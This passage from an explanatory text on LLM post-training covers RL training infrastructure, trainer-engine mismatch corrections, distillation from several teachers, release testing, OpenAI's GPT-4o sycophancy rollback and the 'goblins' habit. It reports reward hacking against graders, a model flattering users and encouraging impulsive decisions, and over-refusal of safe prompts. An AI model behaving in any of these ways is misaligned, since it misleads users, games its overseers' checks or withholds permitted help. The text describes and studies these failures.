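The trainer can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel because they are already available, while the inference engine has to generate them one at a time. For each new token, the engine reads the model's weights from memory again (140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model), although one read serves every answer in the batch. *APRIL* (2025) reports that generation takes more than 90% of total runtime. Other measurements range from 50% to 80%.

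Rollouts also differ enormously in length. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart covering a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
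| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Tools account for only part of the difference. A competitive programming problem takes 34 minutes in a single turn, presumably spent almost entirely on reasoning. A software engineering task takes hundreds of turns, at roughly 22 seconds each.

In the simplest system, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch to finish. If a batch contained one typical instruction-following task and one typical software task, the slot for the short task would be busy for 2 minutes out of 93, or about 2% of the time. These times are medians, so half of the software tasks take even longer. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the "severe GPU underutilization" in the systems of the time to this long tail. *APRIL* partly fixes this by starting more rollouts than the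 batch needs, training as soon as enough have finished, and continuing the others in a later round.

The chips can also sit idle during a rollout. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training a model to operate a desktop computer, where single attempts took more than 40 minutes. Part of that time is spent loading applications and entering content, which happens on ordinary processors. Patel and AJ point out in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that most environments run on servers without GPUs, so developers have to plan that capacity separately.

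### Asynchronous training

Most large runs now avoid the wait by generating and training at the same time. The trainer takes finished groups as they arrive, while the engine keeps generating more. The drawback is *staleness*, which means the trainer uses rollouts generated by an earlier version of the policy.

A long rollout can span several versions of the weights. When new weights arrive in the middle of a turn, Beam's engine loads them and continues with cached values computed by the old weights. At the start of the next turn, it recomputes the cached values for the whole conversation with the new weights. The system records which version wrote each token. Based on these records, the largest source of staleness was the difference in version between rollouts of the same group, while time spent queueing for the trainer contributed less. GRPO needs the whole group to compute an average, so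 answers that finish early presumably become stale while waiting for the slowest one.

Microsoft AI sends new weights to the engine after every five gradient steps and discards any rollout more than eight updates old, so the oldest data it uses is 40 steps behind. The drawback of a limit like this is that it is most likely to discard the longest rollouts, which tend to come from the hardest problems. Microsoft AI also lowered its learning rate by 10% as answers grew longer, so that the policy would change less while the model was writing them.

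The amount of staleness a run can tolerate seems to depend on the task. In the Meta experiments, mathematics training tolerated much older weights than chat training did. Some developers still train synchronously for part of the process. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an asynchronous stage followed by a synchronous one, and Microsoft AI keeps synchronous training for small experiments and debugging.

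### Why the two engines disagree

Even with no staleness, the trainer and the inference engine assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a crude 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Formats used in training are much more precise, but the two programs still add in different orders. They may also use different levels of precision, and either can have bugs that the other doesn't.

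Small errors matter because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so errors in the same direction compound. If the trainer's probability for each token is 0.1% lower than the engine's, its probability for a 10,000-token answer is about 22,000 times lower. If the errors were random, with a typical size of 0.1% in either direction, they would mostly cancel, and the two probabilities for the whole answer would usually agree to within about 10%.

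Sampling rules can introduce a one-sided error. Microsoft AI's engine uses top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and draws from those that make up the top 97% of the probability. The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, which raises each by up to about 3%. If the trainer doesn't drop the same tokens, its probabilities for the sampled tokens are consistently lower than the engine's. Microsoft AI found that such a mismatch could make training diverge within a few steps.

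Many frontier models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which add another source of disagreement between the trainer and the engine. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts; MAI-Thinking-1 uses 8 out of 512. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to one expert in the trainer and the other in the engine. The token then passes through different weights, so the difference in output may no longer be small.

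The trainer improves its own version of the policy, but people use the version that runs in the inference engine. The method in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) therefore aims to improve the inference engine's version.

### Correcting the mismatch

Developers can prevent some disagreements between the engine and the trainer. With *routing replay*, the engine records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI do this, and the open training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) supports it. Microsoft AI also replays the list of tokens that top-p sampling dropped, and runs the engine and trainer at the same 16-bit precision.

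*Importance sampling* corrects for the remaining difference. It multiplies each token's update by $p/q$, where $q$ is the probability the engine gave the token when choosing it and $p$ is the trainer's probability for the same token. If the engine gave the token 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.45, the update is multiplied by 0.9. For a rare token with 0.01 from the engine and 0.05 from the trainer, it is multiplied by 5, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch's update. *Truncated* importance sampling caps the weight, for instance at 2, which makes training more stable but the correction inexact.

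Marek and Ryabinin trace the instability to something more specific. Imagine that every answer earns a reward of 1, so that there is nothing to learn. When $p$ and $q$ match, the updates cancel out on average. Now suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B, and the trainer gives each 50% while the engine picks A 60% of the time. Each A pushes the trainer's score for A up by 0.5, and each B pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is

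$$0.6\times 0.5-0.4\times 0.5=0.1$$

So the trainer moves towards the engine's habit of preferring A. It then sends its new weights to the engine, whose bias is still there and now adds to a policy that already leans towards A. Marek and Ryabinin call this *drift*. In general, with $s$ for the direction that makes the sampled token more likely and $\bar s$ for its average over the engine's choices,

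$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the second term depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. *Score centering* subtracts $\bar s$ from every update. In the example, each A now pushes by 0.4 and each B by −0.6, so the average is zero. GRPO's subtraction of the group average doesn't remove the drift, because it balances the rewards over a whole prompt, but the expected advantage is still positive halfway through a promising answer.

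The exact correction needs the engine's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Storing these probabilities for a batch of 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 TB. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and estimate the rest from the trainer. In their tests, this worked as well as the exact correction and added less than 1% to the running time.

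In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with progressively coarser arithmetic in the engine. With 8-bit numbers, training was stable without any correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. With a 4-bit cache, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling reached 51%. In the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

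The ranking changed with stale weights. When a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained with an engine that received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with importance sampling. This makes sense because score centering removes the drift, but the model still learns from the choices of an old policy.

These settings are deliberately extreme. Under milder mismatch, the best methods performed about the same in the short runs that Marek and Ryabinin were able to do, and Marek and Ryabinin assume that drift builds up over longer runs. That would explain why one group found 8-bit generation stable with a simple correction, while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge even at 16 bits. Nobody has published a direct comparison over a full-length frontier run, but developers have adopted the paper's approach without waiting for one. The paper appeared in September 2026, and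 by December Lambert had listed the training service Tinker and the model Ripple-65B among its adopters.

### Watching a run

A training run can go wrong while every machine works normally, so engineers track measurements at each step. The reward should rise, but a rising reward can also mean the policy is exploiting a flaw in the grader. Reflection AI therefore had a separate judge compare Beam's chat answers with those of other models on prompts outside the training set. With the first version of the training recipe, results peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. Results levelled off early with the second version and kept improving to the end with the third, which included fixes for the exploits.

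The KL divergence from the reference model shows how far training has moved the policy, while the KL divergence between the trainer and the inference engine should stay close to zero. At Microsoft AI, the trainer-engine divergence spiked when the model began mixing foreign words into its English reasoning. A small penalty for non-English words helped, and top-p sampling worked about as well.

Answer length can grow because harder problems need more reasoning or because the reward model likes long answers. Microsoft AI's length penalty tries to tell these apart by scaling with the share of attempts that solve the problem:

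$$\text{penalty}=0.25\times\text{pass rate}\times\frac{\text{length}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

An answer half the maximum length loses 0.1 on a problem the policy solves 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solves 10% of the time.

Entropy measures how varied the policy's next-token choices are. If it falls too far, all the answers in a group look alike and there is little to compare, while too much entropy makes the text incoherent. Microsoft AI aims for an average of 0.3, which is about as uncertain as choosing among 1.35 equally likely tokens, so most tokens are close to certain. When entropy drops below the target, the system raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster, and it lowers the limit when entropy is too high. This worked better than adding an entropy bonus to the objective, which had also proved unreliable in the Meta experiments.

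Engineers also monitor the size of the gradient. PPO-style clipping does not limit corrective updates, and Microsoft AI found that these updates sometimes caused catastrophic spikes. The company therefore capped the probability ratio at 50 in every case.

When a collapse shows up in these curves, going back to a recent checkpoint may not fix it. Microsoft AI found that the weights were often already damaged many steps earlier. It took about a million good answers from the failed run, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them, and continued training from there. This keeps most of what the model had learned but discards the accumulated numerical errors.

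### Bugs and small settings

Some bugs affect training without crashing it. If a system stores a rollout as text and converts it back to tokens for training, the same word may split differently the second time. The trainer then computes probabilities for tokens that the engine never produced. *Miles v0.1* lists a "token-in-token-out" mode, which avoids this by passing the original tokens to the trainer. If a judge stops responding and the system lets answers through unreviewed, the policy may earn rewards for cheating. Beam's system can therefore count a rollout as failed when the judge remains unavailable after several tries.

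Other failures do cause crashes, but the reasons are hard to guess. Some of Beam's training jobs ran out of memory even though every rollout was within the length limit. The text had led the router to send too many tokens to the same few experts, in some cases because the model was repeating itself. Microsoft AI runs a monitor for the opposite problem, in which every component appears healthy but training has stopped advancing.

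Settings that a paper might leave to an appendix can change the outcome. Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in its SFT examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The model's chat score before reinforcement learning stayed the same, but the model then improved much faster under an identical recipe. The right value for the optimiser's small damping constant evidently depends on the setup. The Meta team raised it to steady DPO, while Microsoft AI trained stably with GRPO at $10^{-15}$, far below the $10^{-8}$ of its own pretraining.

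Small trial runs don't catch every failure. Challapally (2026), in *Engineering and algorithmic interventions for multimodal post-training at Microsoft scale*, writes that the published algorithms work as described, but that some failures appear only at production scale. If drift builds up with every step, a short trial would miss it.

### Preference training and long agent tasks

Long agent tasks cause most of the trouble with idle chips, sandboxes and stale weights. Preference training on ordinary chat needs a single answer per prompt and no tools, so its rollouts finish sooner and closer together. Agent tasks also need compute that chat mostly doesn't, because the engine has to reread a conversation that grows with every turn. Beam's cache held over 94% of that text, but the uncached input still contained more tokens than the model generated for much of the run. According to Lambert, supervision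 also adds compute, and OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

The mismatch between engines affects both kinds of training and grows with the length of the answer. It is therefore also a problem in chat training when the model reasons at length before replying.

Only preference training has a reward that can go out of date during the run. Every two weeks, Reflection AI collected new human judgements of Beam's answers on 200 to 300 prompts, with five people labelling each pair. Early on, the raters' overall preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. As the model improved, staying on the point mattered more. A judge calibrated to the early labels would have kept rewarding coverage. Reflection AI also switched the judge from scoring each answer separately to comparing it with a fixed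 answer, because the separate scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the scale.

A learned reward can also miss a serious fault in an otherwise good answer. In an audit at Microsoft AI, the reward model gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. Averaging that score with a safety score could have left such answers with a positive reward, so the system gives them the minimum reward regardless of their other scores.

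The two kinds of training can interfere with each other when one model goes through both. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began to ask needless questions in ordinary chat. Reflection AI added one grader that penalised unnecessary questions and another that penalised holding back an answer. It weighted each grader by how often that grader's warnings agreed with human labels.

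## Assembling, testing and releasing the final model

Developers train for conversation, coding, web research and safety with different data and rewards, often in separate teams, but they release a single model. Teaching the model one skill can make it worse at another, as when chat training reduced mathematical ability in the Meta experiments. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the "see-saw" effect.

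### Repeated rounds

In 2024, developers usually combined everything into one training loop and repeated it. Llama 3.1 went through six rounds of preference training, one more than Llama 2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 340B went through four, according to Interconnects. Meta's loop for Llama 3 consisted of rejection sampling, SFT on the chosen answers, and DPO on preference pairs. A member of the team said this loop gave the best results and was convenient, because groups working on coding or mathematics could prepare data separately and feed it into the same process.

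The number of rounds depended more on logistics than theory. Labels arrived in batches, and small runs showed early whether the model was improving. Apple, which used a similar loop, found that the best model after SFT did not always become the best model after RLHF. It therefore also sampled several answers from each candidate and used a reward model to measure the quality of the best ones, to gauge how much reinforcement learning could improve that candidate.

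Tülu 3 instead ran its three stages one after another. In both recipes, one set of weights went through every kind of training, and developers had to repair any damage from one kind with more data from another.

### One student, several teachers

Xiaomi's developers introduced a different method, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), with MiMo-V2-Flash. They first gave the base model a broad round of SFT. From that model, they used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, each with its own tasks and rewards, in areas such as coding, search, mathematics and safety. Finally, they trained a single student on what all the specialists taught it.

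Suppose the student receives a mathematics problem. It writes its own answer, and the system passes that answer to the mathematics specialist, which writes nothing. The specialist only computes the probability that it would have given each token in the student's answer. The advantage of a token is then

$$A_t=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

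If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is ln 3, or 1.10, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. The advantage is zero when the two probabilities are equal. GRPO uses one advantage for the whole answer, but here each token has its own, so training can correct a single bad step in an otherwise good solution. As in RLHF, the student learns from its own answers, including its mistakes.

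The method reduces the see-saw partly because each specialist trains alone, so a reward for friendly conversation can't weaken the mathematics teacher. The student also has a fixed target on every prompt, so the pressure to change stops once it matches the teacher, whereas a reward keeps pushing it towards higher scores. For skills that no specialist had improved, Xiaomi used the student's own starting version as the teacher, which holds those skills roughly in place. Skills can still interfere with one another because they share one set of weights.

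Older ways of combining skills include reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, reinforcement learning on one domain after another, and merging the specialists' weights, for example by averaging them. DeepSeek had used the first of these, but for V4 it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten teachers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines twelve teachers. NVIDIA used MOPD for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super, but not for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also names GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as adopters. Lambert adds the latest GPT models, but only in half a line on a slide.

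These developers don't all use the same loss. The formula above uses only the token the student sampled, which gives a noisy estimate of how much the two models differ. DeepSeek instead compares the two models' probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much space, so the system stores the values from each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them. For a model the size of V4-Pro, that means storing 7,168 values per position, about one eighteenth of the data.

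Developers also differ on whether to use a reward alongside the teacher's signal. Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward-based advantage by default, so the student can surpass its teachers. Solar Open 2's developers deliberately gave up that possibility because they aimed to match the specialists.

### How much the student keeps

Xiaomi's own results are mostly good:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
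|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts (chat) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched its teachers in mathematics and nearly matched them in software, but in web research it achieved only about a third of the available gain. It got worse at creative writing, even though the best teacher for that was the student's own starting version.

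Reflection AI trained its model Beam with two teachers. The agentic teacher supervised all the mathematics and coding, the alignment teacher supervised all the conversation and safety, and each supervised about half of the instruction following. On a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers, the agentic teacher scored 0.2, the alignment teacher 10.7 and the merged student 11.3, so the student kept the alignment teacher's lower tendency to guess. In coding, the student scored higher than the agentic teacher on one benchmark (67.1 against 62.2) and lower on another (40.2 against 43.4). SFT on examples from both teachers had not matched their performance.

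Controlled comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether MOPD is the best way to merge. *MOPD* (2026), from the MiMo team, reports that the method closed 91–95% of the gap between student and teachers in every domain and beat mixed reinforcement learning, sequential training and weight merging. It also reports that training was stable only when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student.

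In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from plain MOPD. They trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from a three-billion-parameter model and measured how much of the specialists' gains one student kept. Plain MOPD kept 35.6%, mixed reinforcement learning 49.3%, and the better of two weight-merging methods 71.7%. The main problem was answer length. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers were so short that they supplied only 0.99% of the tokens in the update. The student kept 83.4% when the researchers balanced the tokens, gave extra weight to skills that lagged behind their teachers, and recomputed the student's probabilities before each update.

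Xiaomi divides each answer's loss by its length, so short and long answers count equally. This may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Beam's loss averages over all tokens and its student still followed instructions slightly better than the alignment teacher. The result depends heavily on settings that the method's name doesn't specify.

Benchmarks that resemble the training tasks can also overstate how well the merge worked. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained eight-billion-parameter students that reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on familiar types of mathematics problems. On harder problems, the students did worse than the model they had started from, even when a larger teacher was good at those problems. In another experiment, a student improved at coding and at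 handling long documents, but made almost no progress on coding tasks that involved long documents. Scores on the harder problems fell by an average of 15.7 points with mixed reinforcement learning, compared with 11.2 with MOPD. Combining broader training data with a stronger teacher removed the loss.

Reflection AI looked for a related weakness that it calls "split-braining", where the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on how the prompt looks. It hid hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations and saw no significant drop in performance. However, the models sometimes ignored small changes to these prompts, such as a request for a different output format.

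The developer also has to decide when to stop distillation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that benchmark scores improved at different speeds during distillation, and that some peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA ended the first stage at step 30. The developer can still trade one skill against another, but now does so by choosing a checkpoint.

### Deciding whether to release

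The developer now has a candidate model and needs to know whether it is better than the one people already use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks a new version of ChatGPT went through at the time: automatic benchmarks, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users.

Automatic benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, and the score can depend on the tools the model is given. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. A small lead of one version over another can also be luck, so Reflection AI resampled its test tasks 10,000 times to check. The resulting error margins don't account for consistent mistakes by the grader, or for the chance that a second training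 run would have turned out differently.

In a blind comparison, people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. This is the most direct test of whether people like the answers, but it is slow, so developers often calibrate a judge model to human choices and use the judge between rounds of human testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a judge that compared models on 455 prompts and predicted that people would prefer Beam to the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons. Human raters did so in 56.3%. A match that close should not be expected, because the margin of error was about six points either way if the raters saw the 200 to 300 prompts that Reflection AI normally used. Raters also usually judge one exchange on somebody else's question, so they have little chance to notice how a model affects a person who talks to it every day.

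A live trial, or A/B test, comes closer to real use. The developer gives the candidate model to a small share of users and compares their ratings, choices between answers and usage with everyone else's. But these numbers measure what people like at the time, and an average can hide harm to a few users.

OpenAI's expert testers spend long sessions with each candidate in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They can notice things nobody has written a test for. Their findings are hard to weigh against precise scores from large samples, though, because they rest on a few people's sense that something is wrong.

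Safety evaluations can block a release. In early 2025, the OpenAI tests that could do so mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked problems such as deception and invented facts, but usually did not delay a launch over them. Later, for GPT-5.5, it estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content on anonymised requests that resembled normal traffic. For GPT-6 Astra, it used difficult requests from production and from human attackers, and counted refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe answers, so that a model could not pass by refusing everything.

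These tests can be wrong in either direction. GPT-5.5 got a low score of 0.868 for hateful content, but OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow. The timing of tests also matters, because developers now use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use.

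### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The model had become markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Each ChatGPT update combined many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately. OpenAI meant this one to make better use of user feedback and memory, and to add fresher data. It included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory made the sycophancy worse in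 some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes to the reward that look safe separately can together push a model towards flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old reward scored an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and that each of two changes reduced that lead by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.2 ahead. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it. OpenAI didn't publish its actual reward weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so how much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain.

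The offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. In the live trial, users seemed to like the new version. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because the results OpenAI looked at in such trials included thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ones.

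Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, even though staff had discussed that risk for some time. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over these impressions, mainly because of users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI watched early use for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

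OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account in May set out changes to the release process. OpenAI said it would:

- treat personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the live trial looks good
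- add tests for sycophancy to the checks before release
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

The commitment on blocking launches most directly addresses the decision to launch. A sycophancy test would have caught this fault, but there might be no test yet for the next one, and then the company has to be willing to act on its testers' doubts.

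### Goblins

OpenAI had also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. Training for one of these, "Nerdy", later unintentionally made OpenAI's models mention goblins repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins back to at least GPT-5.1. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

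The first clue was that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. Its instructions called for playful language, which partly explained this. The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

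That didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions. When the team tracked mentions during training, they rose by almost the same proportion with and without those instructions. Reinforcement learning had changed weights that the model uses in all conversations. The developers had also reused some of the model's answers as SFT examples, and GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is good evidence that the reward amplified the habit and that the habit spread. It is less clear how much of the spread came through the reused examples, since OpenAI reports no comparison without them.

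OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. So OpenAI instructed the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that people found this instruction when OpenAI published material for Codex. OpenAI explained the goblin mentions within days.

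Reflection AI has tried to forecast this kind of growth before a run begins. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of answers, and the reward favours it by $g$ standard deviations within each group, its log-odds $L$ should change at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2cg\,p(1-p)$$

where $c$ is a constant that the developers fit once, on a completed run. At the same $g$, the log-odds of a habit found in 10% of answers grow about nine times as fast as those of a habit found in 1%. If this applies to goblins, reusing answers that contain them would both raise the starting level and speed up the growth in the next model. Reflection AI reports that the equation correctly predicted which misbehaviours training would amplify under different rewards, and used it to reduce formulaic structure and needless formatting in Beam's answers. The forecast needs a grader that can recognise the behaviour, so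 it would have helped OpenAI only after somebody had thought to count goblins.

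## What the human feedback stage changes in deployed behaviour

One reward produced the goblins by accident, but most of the changes from preference training are intended. Isolating them takes some care because published comparisons often set a base model against a finished chat model, which has also been through SFT. The most useful evidence therefore comes from projects that scored their models after each stage.

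### Following instructions

Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank InstructGPT's answers and flag specific faults in them. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often. But the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up even less often, so reinforcement learning undid part of the improvement. Labellers still preferred the final model, evidently because they cared more about other qualities.

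The Tülu 3 report (2024) gives scores after each training stage for an eight-billion-parameter model. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, the model scored 72.8 after SFT, 81.1 after DPO (the preference training stage) and 82.4 after RLVR. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5 over the same stages. Preference training substantially improved instruction following here, but the stages after SFT weakened some of the refusal behaviour that SFT had taught. GPT-4o supplied the preference labels, so these are effects of training on preferences, not of human judgement.

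### Refusals

A chat model can answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and training against one mistake tends to cause the other. Suppose labellers preferred the refusal in nearly every training pair containing the word "kill". The reward model can then lower its loss by scoring refusals highly whenever the word appears, and the policy will refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

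In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 2's largest chat model fully refused 38% of them with Meta's original system prompt and 14% without it. Much of the over-caution that users met in 2023 therefore came from written instructions and could be removed without retraining.

With GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI began scoring the model's answers during training instead of teaching it to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. The reward multiplies a rating for helpfulness by a rating for safety, so a dangerous answer receives almost nothing however useful it is, and a bare refusal receives little because it is unhelpful. On a borderline question, the highest reward goes to an answer that gives the safe part of the information or suggests an alternative.

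### Tone and format

Lin and colleagues (2023) took answers from Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter chat model and checked how its base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 78% of the tokens first and 92% in its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as those in openings, transitions and safety disclaimers.

This comparison makes post-training look more superficial than it is. At each position, the base model was given the chat model's answer up to that point, and a helpful first sentence makes a helpful second one likely. Given only the prompt, the base model might have continued it with more questions. Still, the result fits the common impression that post-training changes the manner of an answer more than its content.

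People's votes can depend heavily on an answer's style. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous answers, and it reached second place. That version, which LMArena later described as customised for human preference, gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version Meta released for download ranked around thirtieth. The two models may have differed in other ways, so style may not explain the whole gap, but the gap shows that a developer can climb far up a preference ranking without improving the model it releases.

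### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) tested this on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 points after post-training.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why. Suppose the base model gives one answer to a question 70% of the time and another 30%, and these probabilities are well calibrated. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 2 points higher and $\beta=1$, the odds go from 7:3 to about 17:1, and the probability of that answer rises to 0.95. Training has added no information about the question, so the likelier answer will still be wrong 30% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that dividing an RLHF model's log-probabilities by 2.5 mostly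 repaired its calibration, which suggests that the model retains information about which answers are uncertain but exaggerates the differences in probability. In the example, the same correction would bring 0.95 back to 0.76.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and chat users see phrases like "I'm fairly sure" rather than these probabilities. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked several RLHF models to state their confidence in words or numbers. The stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities, with roughly half the error.

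### Variety

Kirk and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarise Reddit posts. After RLHF, the model's summaries of the same post were far more alike, and its summaries of different posts also became more alike. Raising the KL penalty did not restore the variety. But the RLHF model handled unfamiliar material, such as news articles, better than the SFT model did. A developer who wants reliable answers may well accept less variety in return for this, but a novelist asking for ideas probably wouldn't.

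The loss of variety is still visible in newer models. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In most answers, time was a river, and in most of the rest it was a weaver. Because these were finished models trained on much the same text, the study can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training.

Jiayi Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a specific cause. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even between two answers of equal quality. Suppose the learned reward is true quality $r_0$ plus a bonus $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for answers that the reference model finds likely. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

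$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_0(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 5, so two equally good metaphors that start with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 88% and 12%. The paper did find this bias toward likelier answers in existing preference data. Asking the model for five answers along with their probabilities is a simple partial remedy. In creative writing it raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, because the model could still produce rarer answers that ordinary prompts didn't elicit.

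### How sycophancy grows

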